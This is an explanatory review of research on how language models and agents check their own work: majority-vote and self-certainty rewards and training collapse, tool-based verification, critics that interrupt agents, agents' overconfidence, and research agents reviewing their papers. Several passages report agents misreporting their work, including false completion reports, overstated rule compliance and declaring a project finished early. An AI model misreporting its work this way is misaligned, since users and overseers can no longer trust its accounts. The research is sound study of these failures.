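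Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen and Llama models using either majority voting or self-certainty as the reward. Majority voting helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose developers had trained it on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical material. Qwen2.5-3B, a larger general-purpose model, improved on science questions for a while, but after 500 steps it collapsed to a single output. Training on self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

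The researchers had kept only questions that a model answered correctly in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so these questions were not hopelessly difficult. A field where the model never answers many of the questions correctly would probably be harder still.

A weak model can be prepared to learn from its own majority answers. Llama 3.2 3B improved with this training after researchers first trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and then on 43,500 worked solutions with full reasoning. It didn't improve when they removed the reasoning from the solutions. But the worked solutions had correct final answers, so this preparation requires a field where people can already tell which answers are right.

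In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether wrong labels cause collapse. When trained with ordinary majority voting, three sizes of Qwen3 improved and then quickly got worse, and the share of correct labels began falling before accuracy did. When the researchers left out every question with a wrong majority label, training stayed stable. Removing those questions probably also made the training set easier, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the labels, but it is still good evidence that wrong labels eventually do harm.

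### Why wrong labels can cancel out

Wilson and colleagues argue that sharpening is the wrong explanation for the early gains, because that explanation treats each question separately. In practice, training adds up the small weight changes from all the questions in a batch and applies the total to the model. Because the questions share the same weights, each one affects the model's answers to the others.

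At batch sizes of 64 to 128, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question came from training on that question itself. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the researchers estimate that the whole update raised the model's chance of answering correctly on 82% of those questions.

A wrong label therefore matters mainly through what it adds to the sum. Picture each contribution as an arrow of length 1. If B arrows point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their sum has a length of only about √B. If they share a direction, the sum grows much faster. In general,

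length of the sum = √(B × (1 + (B − 1)·ρ)),

where ρ is the average cosine between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if their directions are unrelated. *Error coherence* is the value of ρ for the errors, meaning the differences between the contributions from majority labels and those from true answers.

Suppose 30% of the questions have wrong labels, all arrows have length 1, and ρ is 0.022 for the contributions from true answers. The table shows the total size of the errors relative to the true signal.

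| Questions in the batch | Length of true signal | Errors with ρ = 0 | Errors with ρ = 0.022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 41 | 9 (21% of signal) | 14 (35%) |
| 2,560 | 383 | 28 (7%) | 117 (31%) |

A larger batch removes most of the unrelated errors, but errors that share a direction never fall below about 30% of the signal. Wilson and colleagues measured a ρ of 0.022 for true contributions from questions where the majority answer was right, and 0.0066 where it was wrong. For the errors, ρ was at most 0.0004, about the same as for completely random rewards. Perhaps this is because each mistake requires a different change to the weights, while careful calculation helps on many questions.

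### Random errors shrink an update without turning it

If errors are entirely random, their average effect can be worked out exactly. Let r be the true reward, 0 or 1, and suppose that each reward flips to the other value with probability e. The expected reward is

(1 − e)·r + e·(1 − r) = e + (1 − 2e)·r.

The first term is the same for every answer, so it disappears when training subtracts the group average, leaving the true signal multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 30% of the rewards flipped, the expected update is 40% of its normal size but in the same direction. The expected update vanishes at 50% and reverses above that.

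The multiplier is again the judge's true-positive rate (TPR) minus its false-positive rate (FPR). Random flips with probability e give a TPR of 1 − e and an FPR of e, so the multiplier is 1 − 2e. The same formula holds for a judge with other error rates, as long as its errors depend only on whether an answer is right.

Flipped rewards still harm training, because they make the update smaller and noisier. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered accuracy by 3 to 4.7 points.

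Majority-vote errors are not random flips, so Wilson and colleagues compared the updates directly on five models. They split the questions into two halves and computed the cosine between the two halves' updates. Even two updates based on true answers differ, because they come from different questions, so their cosine is the most that majority voting could be expected to reach. The last column gives the estimated cosine for an unlimited number of questions, which corrects for this noise.

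| Model | True answers on both halves | Majority votes on one half, true answers on the other | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

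On all five models, majority votes and true answers gave the same expected direction, within the margin of error. (An estimated cosine can exceed the true maximum of 1.)

However, the comparison leaves out questions on which all 16 answers were right or all were wrong, because true rewards give no direction there. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this excluded 92 of 256 questions. When all 16 answers are wrong, a majority vote can still reward one of them. Such questions would be common in a field the model doesn't know, so the result is weak evidence about the hardest questions.

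### When errors follow a rule

Wilson and colleagues corrupted the true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways, to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. In one version, they flipped a share of the rewards at random. In the other, they flipped the same share by a rule that picked the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones. The rule favours short right answers over long ones on every question, so its errors push the model in the same direction.

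| Share of rewards flipped | Corrected cosine, random flips | Corrected cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

With 30% flipped by the rule, the update points slightly away from the true direction.

Confidence rewards have a milder form of this problem because they favour confident answers on every question. On the same model, Intuitor's corrected cosine was 0.902, or 0.969 after controlling for answer length. On the two Llama models, the length-controlled cosine was only 0.76 to 0.79. Self-certainty may have failed more widely than majority voting in Rahman and colleagues' experiments because a majority vote differs from the true reward only where the majority is wrong.

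Rahman and colleagues also tested errors like a model's own, by replacing correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models trained on mathematics and science kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels replaced. Llama models trained on the same subjects, and Qwen models trained on unfamiliar graph puzzles, got worse once half the labels were wrong. Strong models can evidently learn despite many such errors, but models tolerate fewer when they start with less relevant knowledge.

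### Training on true answers still ends ahead

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each reward, using the same questions in the same order. After 20 steps, rewarding the majority answer had raised the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points from rewarding true answers. But the accuracy of a vote over 64 answers rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% when true answers were rewarded. Most of the gain from majority voting was therefore sharpening, meaning that single answers agreed more often with what the vote would already have chosen.

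The model learned something new. Its majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems. By step 20, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would change. None of these problems had been in a training batch, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions.

Doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close the gap to training on true answers. The researchers conclude that something other than the direction of individual updates must cause the gap. They did two short runs for each reward, all on one model.

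### Two accounts of different stages

The two accounts conflict on one point. If training only sharpened the model's answers to each question separately, wrong majority answers on unseen problems could not become right, but some did. He et al. found the same thing when they trained a model on six problems, one at a time, for which its most rewarded answer was mostly wrong. The model learned to solve two problems it had not trained on.

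Otherwise, the accounts mostly cover different periods. Wilson and colleagues compared updates during the first 20 steps, whereas collapse often takes hundreds. It is still unclear how errors that cancel out at the beginning can ruin a model later.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a possible explanation. The starting point is another result from He and colleagues, who found that training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. In Ding's simplified model, every problem has two possible answers, and the strength of the model's preference on problem *i* is

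zᵢ = uᵢ + λ·v.

The term uᵢ is specific to that problem, while v shifts the answers to all problems in the same direction, with strength λ. In a language model, v might be a tendency to favour a certain number or format.

With N problems, each uᵢ receives only 1/N of the training signal, but v receives all of it. While the model is undecided, a small accidental shift in v changes some majority answers. The next round of training rewards the changed answers, which increases the shift. Once the model has settled on an answer to each problem, the shift dies away. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle, so the shift has more time to grow.

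With three sampled answers per problem, a shared shift grows until the model gives its preferred answers about 79% of the time. The critical number of problems is roughly

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²·G),

where δ is the size of the initial accidental shift and G is larger when the model starts out less sure. In one simulation, where λ was 0.1 and the model gave its preferred answers 62% of the time at the start, the critical number was about 536. Above it, the model came to give the same answer to every problem, and accuracy fell from 80% to 50% while the reward rose to nearly 1.

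Ding also trained a small neural network to pick which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. A version that could not shift all its answers in the same direction never collapsed, and collapse returned when Ding added a shift shared by all answers. But forecasts of collapse based on the network before training were right in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

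This mechanism could connect the two accounts. Wilson and colleagues found that errors at different training steps were only slightly related, with an average cosine of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for the signal from true answers. The small part the errors share could have little effect on any one update and still build up, because each update changes the answers that supply the next labels. This is an inference, since nobody has yet tracked how closely a language model's errors are related across training steps until the model collapsed.

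The accounts still suggest different precautions. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied questions, because errors may accumulate when a model sees the same ones repeatedly. But in the experiment by He and colleagues, the model trained on 32 problems stayed stable while seeing each one 600 times, whereas the model trained on 16,384 problems collapsed within little more than one pass through them. On the evidence so far, small sets of questions seem safer for long runs, though they also limit what the model can learn.

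### Adding a few true answers

Another option is to pay experts for some of the answers. Wang and colleagues used true answers for 20% of the questions and compared several ways of choosing those questions. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Training | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
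| 20% true answers, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% true answers, chosen with the answer key | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE, 20% true answers | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers only | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Supplying true answers for a random fifth of the questions made almost no difference. Supplying them for the questions where a wrong label would distort the rewards most worked better on the two larger models, but picking those questions requires knowing the answers in advance.

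CARE, the researchers' own method, has to guess which majority labels are wrong. It sorts the questions in each batch into three groups, using signals such as how much the model's answers vary. It keeps the majority label where that is probably right, buys a true answer where a wrong label would probably distort the rewards most, and discards the rest. CARE beat even a method that used the answer key to choose which answers to buy but kept the majority labels for all the other questions. Much of CARE's advantage therefore seems to come from discarding doubtful labels. In another comparison, training only on the purchased answers worked better than also using majority labels for the other questions.

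A tool can also provide the outside check. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that rewarded the majority answer only if it had a Lean proof. Across three models, this did about as well as training on true answers (for example, 35.40% against 35.56% on average over nine tests). Even a poor check can help if it only adjusts the vote. In another study, only 25 to 39% of the answers that a tool-based checker approved were right. Giving those answers more weight still beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, but using the checker to discard answers made the results worse.

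## Software and office agents that check their work with tools

Running a program or looking up a fact can give a model new evidence. Tools can supply this evidence during training, and an agent can also use them while it works, without changing its weights.

Suppose a monthly sales report leaves out orders from the last day of the month, and someone asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent finds that the program selects orders dated before 31 March and changes this to "up to 31 March". It adds a made-up order dated 31 March, runs the program, sees the order in the report and reports that the task is done.

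| Step | What the agent has to judge |
|---|---|
| Read the request | What the user wants |
| Edit the program | Where the fault is and what would repair it |
| Choose a check | Which test would expose a mistake |
| Run the program | Nothing |
| Read the result | Whether the output is right |
| Stop or continue | Whether the evidence is enough, and whether another change would help |

The computer runs the program the same way however confident the model is. But the model decides what to run and interprets the result, so every step except running the program depends on its judgement.

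### The first loops with outside signals

*Reflexion* (2023) describes an agent that learns from failed attempts without training. After each failure, the model writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. The outside signal that an attempt had failed depended on the task. In AlfWorld, a simulated household where the agent finds and moves objects, the simulation reported whether the task was complete. On HotpotQA the signal came from the answer key, and on programming problems it came from running tests that the model had written itself. Success rose by 22 percentage points in AlfWorld and 20 on HotpotQA. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, Shinn and colleagues reported 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 at the time.

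In *CRITIC* (2023), a model checks its answers with tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The model writes an answer, consults the tool, criticises the answer using the result and revises it. It repeats this until its own critique indicates that the answer is correct, or until it reaches a set number of rounds.

### A spreadsheet agent that recalculates its work

Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, measured how much such checking adds in Leni, a commercial AI business analyst. Dastidar founded and runs the company that sells Leni, and his team built the system and ran the tests. Nobody has independently replicated the tests.

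When Leni edits a spreadsheet, Claude Opus 4.6 writes the formulas using a software library that can't calculate them, so it doesn't see the values they produce. The system then opens the file in LibreOffice, a free office program, recalculates every formula and reads the values back. A small model trained for this job compares them with the request. If it flags a discrepancy, Claude tries to fix it and the small model checks again, for at most two rounds.

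Claude with a three-line prompt scored 80.25% on 400 spreadsheet tasks, according to the benchmark's public leaderboard. Leni's prompts and tools, including a self-check without recalculation, raised the score to 89.75%. Adding the recalculation loop raised it to 91.25%, a gain of six tasks. Most of the improvement therefore came from parts of the system other than the recalculation loop.

The loop ran on 397 tasks, and Claude's first version was wrong on 40 of them. The small model flagged eight of these, and Claude repaired six. The small model accepted every correct spreadsheet (a true-positive rate of 1) but also the other 32 wrong ones (a false-positive rate of 0.8). Its approval was therefore weak evidence that a spreadsheet was right, since about 90% were right before the check and 92% of those it accepted were right. Recalculation can show that a formula gives 412, but the judge still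 has to know whether the user wanted 412. Dastidar's team has not yet worked out why the judge missed the 32 errors.

Dastidar also models the effect of checking every step of a longer task. The earlier formula for accuracy after a review gives the reliability of each step, with *fix* equal to the share of errors the check catches multiplied by the share of caught errors the agent repairs.

If a task has ten independent steps, each 95% reliable, it succeeds about 60% of the time. A check with Leni's measured rates (20% of errors caught, 75% of those repaired, no false alarms) raises this to 65%, and catching 80% of errors with the same repair rate would raise it to 82%. But if the check with Leni's rates also flagged 5% of correct steps, and the agent spoiled half of those, success would fall to about 50%, which is worse than with no check.

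The small model seemed to be a better judge than Claude, which had written the spreadsheets. When Claude did the comparison instead, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. In a separate test of whether Leni rejects questions with made-up premises, replacing the small trained model with the main model also lowered correct rejections by 4 to 5 points. Dastidar concludes that the checker should be independent of the model that did the work, because a model tends to rationalise its own output.

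That may be right, but the evidence is preliminary. The spreadsheet result rests on a difference of four tasks between single runs. Dastidar also didn't try a different large model as the checker, so specialised training could explain the result just as well as independence. The small model isn't fully independent, since its training included explanations written by Claude Opus 4.6.

### What a passing check leaves out

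The agent in the sales example has not fixed the report. Real orders have a time as well as a date, and the program treats "31 March" as midnight at the start of that day. The made-up order had no time, so the test passed, but the report would still leave out an order placed at three that afternoon.

Tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, notes that many programs that passed HumanEval's original tests failed when other researchers added 80 times as many. Some requirements, such as an instruction not to use a particular library, don't affect a program's behaviour. In Tang's experiments, models followed conventional instructions of this kind more than 99% of the time, but often broke those that differed from how they usually write code. They could state a rule correctly in their plan, break it in the code and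 then overstate how well they had followed it. A simple program that searched the code for violations was more reliable, but someone had to write it first.

When the agent writes the tests itself, the same mistake can appear in both the program and the test. The agent forgot about times of day when it changed the report, and again when it made up the order for the test. Running the test then mainly shows that two pieces of the model's work agree. A misunderstood request is even harder to catch. If the user wanted orders *paid for* by 31 March, the agent could test order dates thoroughly and never discover that it should have used payment dates. Similarly, checking a proof in Lean may not reveal that the theorem was mistranslated.

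Tool feedback can also come too late. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed agent runs on command-line tasks. In half of them, the agent had made its decisive mistake by step 7 and could no longer recover by about step 12, but the first visible failure came only around step 16. Monitoring during the runs caught fewer than 9% of failures before it was too late.

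### How well agents predict their own success

An agent that could accurately estimate its chance of failure could ask for help or stop early. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether models can make such estimates on 100 difficult software repairs, which typically required changes to several files. One copy of a model attempted the repair, and another copy estimated the chance of success before, during and after the attempt. In a final variant, the second copy had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

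| Model | Actual success | Before | A quarter through | Halfway | Three quarters through | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

The estimates barely separated successful repairs from failed ones. This is a more serious problem than a constant overestimate, which a user could subtract. After the attempt, the chance that a model gave a successful repair a higher estimate than a failed one was between 51% and 58%, where guessing would give 50%. Estimates made before the attempt did slightly better (53% to 64%), although the differences are within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible repair makes a model more confident.

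Doubts that arose during the work were no more informative. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% to 17%, but it fell slightly more on successful runs than on failed ones. An agent that gave up whenever its confidence dropped would therefore abandon many runs that were going well.

Telling reviewers to look for bugs made their estimates more realistic and sometimes exposed a real fault. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a repair an 85% chance of success because it added a missing field to a search. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later part of the program would leave the field out of the results, and gave the repair a 25% chance. The repair failed. But for GPT-5.2 Codex, the instruction lowered estimates for good and bad repairs about equally, so it didn't help the model tell them apart.

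The models giving the estimates could read the code but not run it, so these results cover only judgement by reading. An agent that can run good tests should do better. But agents can misreport even whether a step has been done. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), researchers took away a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The agents may have treated work that was no longer theirs as done, but the researchers made both changes at once, so the effect of reassigning the step can't be separated from the effect of removing the tool.

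### An accurate critic can make an agent worse

A separate critic can also watch the agent and interrupt when it predicts a failure. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to do this. On new tasks, the model rated a step from a failed run as riskier than a step from a successful one about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The system could interrupt up to three times per run.

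The researchers tested each type of interruption with and without an adjustment to the critic's confidence, making four versions. The table shows the best version in each case. GAIA consists of tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web.

| Agent and test | Success alone | Success with critic | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, HotpotQA | 70.3% | 70.3% | 0.0 |
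| Qwen3 8B, HotpotQA | 57.0% | 54.7% | −2.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.1, HotpotQA | 64.0% | 38.5% | −25.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.1, GAIA | 46.7% | 16.7% | −30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, AlfWorld | 5.8% | 8.6% | +2.8 |

A critic that interrupts a run can rescue a failing one or disrupt a successful one, so the break-even condition for self-correction applies here too. Suppose the critic rescues a share *r* of the runs that would fail without it and disrupts a share *d* of the runs that would succeed. It then raises the success rate only if the share of runs that would fail without it is greater than d / (r + d).

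In a trial of 50 AlfWorld tasks, the critic rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed (r) and disrupted about 56% of those that would have succeeded (d). At those rates, it could help only if more than 82% of runs failed without it. About 89% did, and the success rate rose with the critic. MiniMax was far more sensitive to the critic, with about 7.3 disruptions for every recovery. If that is the ratio of d to r, the critic would help MiniMax only if more than 88% of its runs failed without it, but on HotpotQA only 36% failed.

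Predicting that a run will fail doesn't show how to save it. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps of runs that would otherwise have succeeded immediately. Undoing a correct answer often made the agent abandon it and start an unnecessary search, which led to more interruptions. In one comparison, Qwen's success rate on HotpotQA was 57% with no critic, 51% with the trained critic and 49% with equally frequent random interruptions.

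Better predictions wouldn't have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that interrupting only the runs that were going to fail would add 4 to 8 points on HotpotQA. Running the agent twice and always picking the better result would add 7 to 11 points, although this assumes a perfect judge, just as the first estimate assumes perfect predictions. The critic's accuracy is less certain than it looks because its test steps came from only 21 tasks. This uncertainty doesn't affect the main finding, which compares the agent's success with and without the critic.

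Whether an intervention is worthwhile also depends on what the agent is about to do. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person. Even if both actions were equally likely to be mistakes, only the email would justify much delay. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) assigned interventions at random within agent runs and found that their effects varied substantially with the action and the situation. Critics normally interrupt runs that already look bad, so without random assignment it is hard to separate the effect of the interruption from the effect of the existing problems.

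### Critics that do help

More specific criticism is sometimes less disruptive. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a critic that gave agents generic warnings about their tool calls had a false-block rate of 9.4%, and one that identified the specific problem had a rate of 2.9%. But more detail doesn't ensure that agents complete more tasks. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced their standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still lower than without a critic, and MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

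Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Opera*, designed a more cautious critic for coding agents. It reviews the work every few turns, and also when the agent repeats a failed command or claims to have finished. It can stay silent, but if it objects, it must cite evidence, describe a single problem and its correction, and state what would show that the problem is solved. A second call to the critic's model then audits the objection and can block it. An objection that passes stays open until evidence shows that the agent has solved the problem, because an agent can follow advice and still fail.

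With GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic and Qwen3.8 27B as the agent, success rose on all three sets of programming tasks.

| Test | No critic | Critic without audits | Critic with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 65.9% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (100 tasks) | 75.3% | 78.3% | 79.3% |
| DeepSWE | 32.4% | 36.9% | 41.3% |

Removing the audits, which also check whether a problem is really solved, eliminated about two thirds of the gain on Terminal-Bench and half the gain on DeepSWE. The critic relied on the agent's record of its commands and results and never ran code itself.

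An agent could also benefit from its own criticism if it was already fairly competent. Two of the stronger agents each gained 6.2 points on DeepSWE when the same model served as both agent and critic. Mei and colleagues think the reviews helped these agents use knowledge they already had. But the critic used extra computing time, and the researchers didn't test whether spending that time on the task itself would have helped as much. The weakest agent, Qwen3.5 9B, gained at most 2.7 points from its own criticism on the other two benchmarks, but at least 12.4 points from GPT-5.6 Sol's. It solved no DeepSWE tasks with any critic. The critic's objections suggest that this agent often misread what the task required, which its own tests would be unlikely to reveal.

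Even this critic disrupted some runs. Among runs that received criticism, the stronger agents solved more tasks they had always failed before, but also failed more tasks they had always solved.

Zhao and colleagues place the check before an action takes effect. Their critic can allow the action, suggest a different one or pause to ask a person. The smaller version is about the same size as the critic that did so much harm in the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues. It was trained on labels for whether an interruption would probably help, based partly on what happened later in each recorded run, whereas the earlier critic was trained to predict failure. It raised success by up to 14 percentage points on 50 programming tasks, a gain of at most seven tasks. The labels are also informed guesses, because nobody could see how a run would have gone with a different decision.

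### Revising past the best version

An agent that can keep checking its work may also keep changing it after it is good enough. In July 2026 the start-up TryAI had four models copy the *Mona Lisa* and *The Starry Night* with simulated coloured pencils. The models could inspect the drawing, compare it with the original and continue. According to IBM's *Researchers gave AI models some colored pencils to copy the Mona Lisa* (2026), all eight final drawings scored below their best earlier version on a measure of similarity to the original. Gemini 3.6 Flash reviewed its *Mona Lisa* 22 times but reached its best score around the fifth attempt. Claude Fable 5 reviewed its version 27 times but improved it almost not at all after the fifth.

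Chance could easily explain why all eight drawings ended below their peak scores. If a drawing's score went up and down at random over ten versions, the last would be the best one time in ten, so all eight would end below their peak about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Gemini's 17 reviews after its best version are better evidence that the model was poor at judging when to stop.

*The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) describes a similar case in which the last version was much worse than the first. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, suggested ways to build a program that makes predictions from a table of data. Its first choice scored 0.930, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In every round the model wrote that this method had performed well, but then proposed others that scored lower, ending at 0.651. The system kept the best result so far, so the final program still scored 0.930. The researchers chose this single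 run as an illustration, but keeping the best result adds little work and is effective whenever there is a reliable score.

Without an external check, the agent has to decide for itself which version is best. The version it rates highest may contain a convincing mistake, as happened when Zhou had a small model choose among its own programs.

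## Research agents that review their own papers

An agent can keep the best version of a paper only if it has a way to score each version, and research papers have no reliable score. A paper's quality depends on whether the question was worth asking, whether the experiments could answer it and whether the conclusions follow. Running the code again can't settle any of this, so the agent needs a reviewer.

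In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do this kind of research with help from several automated reviewers. They took the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper. The researchers who wrote each original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

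One question was whether personality traits in language models could be separately measured and controlled using the changes that training makes to a model's weights, such as when it is trained on cheerful text. The other concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that uses the way such models work internally to detect when the model becomes less accurate on new data, without knowing the right answers.

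Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 for calls to the model, plus credits for computing time. It had five days at first, and the researchers later added a sixth. The engineering went well. The agents read the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the graders rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 ("reject") and the TabPFN paper 1 ("strong reject") on a scale from 1 to 6.

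### What the automated reviews found

The agents could get criticism from four sources. One was a subagent, a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form. The others were outside AI reviewing tools: the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the CMU Paper Reviewer and refine.ink. Kirgis and colleagues considered refine.ink the strongest and allowed each agent one $60 review from it, but only one agent used this.

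The subagent never recommended acceptance. The personality agent's first draft got 3 out of 10. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and each ended in a "weak reject". (The paper gives the total number of rounds as fifteen in one passage and "dozens" in another.) The Stanford tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts.

The table compares some of the graders' criticisms with those in the agents' final self-reviews.

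| Paper | Human grader | Agent's own reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | The five main traits seem hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
| Personality | Counting words typical of a trait may be circular after training on such words | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of the trait |
| Personality | The prose is dense and heavily hedged | A 40-line hedged passage argues with imaginary reviewers |
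| TabPFN | A few failed attempts don't show that no method can work | Six failed statistics don't show that there is no advantage |
| TabPFN | The proposed alarm repeats earlier work | The alarm is off-the-shelf, and the results mostly confirm what people expected |
| TabPFN | The agent rewrote a rival method whose code was public | Beating a rewritten version is weaker evidence than beating the released code |

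The agreement is close, though Kirgis and colleagues chose which criticisms to compare. The reviewers also disagreed in places. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the personality paper, counted as a strength its finding that a model could take on the style of a misbehaving model without misbehaving. The agent's reviewer seems to have dismissed the same finding as nearly true by definition.

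### Why good criticism didn't produce good papers

The subagent graded too leniently, mostly returning "weak reject" for papers that the graders rejected outright. Kirgis and colleagues think harsher grades might have led the agents to change their approach. That is possible, but a weak reject is still a rejection, and ten in a row did not lead to a change.

It is also unclear whether the subagent could tell good papers from bad ones. Both papers were bad, so the experiment gives some evidence of how often the subagent accepts bad papers but none of how often it accepts good ones. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this. Giving the same reviewer the two original papers would have been a useful check.

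The agents also gave too much weight to the Stanford tool. Both cited its favourable verdict in their final reports, although the other reviewers were much more critical. One wrote that a draft read like "a converted internal document". Someone who relies mainly on the most favourable of several reviews will accept more bad papers than any one of the reviewers would. If four reviewers each accept a bad paper 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

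The most serious failure was that the agents didn't change direction, although they did respond to criticism. The personality agent, for example, ran stronger experiments that its reviewer had asked for, and compared its method with a rival that had the same training budget. The result overturned the paper's main claim, which the agent then dropped. But when a criticism concerned the basic design of the research, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats, which made the papers more accurate but no more informative.

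The TabPFN agent used small or artificial tests to reject all six approaches it had considered within the first fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. It then argued that no method of the required kind could work, and spent the rest of the time defending that conclusion.

The agents already had a correct verdict on their papers, but they did not decide to abandon the approach or come up with something else to try. A more accurate verdict would probably not have changed this. If Africa and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, had reviewed every draft in place of the subagent, they would have given lower grades but raised many of the same objections, and the agents could have answered those with the same caveats.

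The agents could easily have afforded to restart. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235, well under half of their budgets. They could also have started subagents that knew nothing of the failed approaches, since they routinely used subagents for other work. Instead, one agent declared its project finished seven hours early, shortly after another rejection.

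Judgement and action are not fully separate here, because deciding which criticism matters most is itself a judgement, and the agents made it badly. The automated reviews listed the most serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The comparison in the table comes from the final reviews, so it doesn't show how early each criticism appeared. The researchers disagree about the cause. Some see a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into their first conclusions.

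### What two papers can show

The two cases are good evidence that an agent can receive sound criticism, have the time and money to act on it, and still fail to do so, but they are too few to show how often this happens. Even if agents succeeded on half of such questions, two failures in a row would occur a quarter of the time.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa added a private remark to his review that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, and that kind of preference could affect a grade. One member of the research team had co-written the original TabPFN paper. But the rejections don't depend only on taste. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have ruled them out before review, and the agents' own reviewers had rejected them too.

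In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team acknowledge that they are known for considering runaway AI self-improvement unlikely to come soon. This view could have influenced how they designed the test and interpreted the agents' records. They have released the graders' reviews and many of the records so that others can check.

The software that ran the agents may also have contributed to the results. A bug forced it to restart the session 14 times in the TabPFN run and 5 times in the personality run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. To test this, the researchers repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. Whenever the agent stopped early, a separate copy of the model reviewed the paper, and the system passed the review to the agent. The reviews were again rejections, and the agent again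 produced no original contribution. But this time it spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

### Finding faults planted in research reports

The subagent recognised two poor papers, but a reviewer often has to find one serious fault in work that is otherwise sound. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Time to REFLECT* on agents that search for information and write reports with citations. These reports have no answer key, so the researchers created known faults.

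The researchers started with records of agents' work and with finished reports. A language model rewrote one step or passage to introduce a particular fault, such as leaving out evidence, and kept everything else the same. Two people with graduate-level training in language processing confirmed that each altered version contained the fault, that the original didn't, and that the change had introduced no other major problem. This produced 472 pairs of original and altered versions: 140 with faults in the agent's reasoning, 132 with faults in its use of tools, and 200 with faults in the report.

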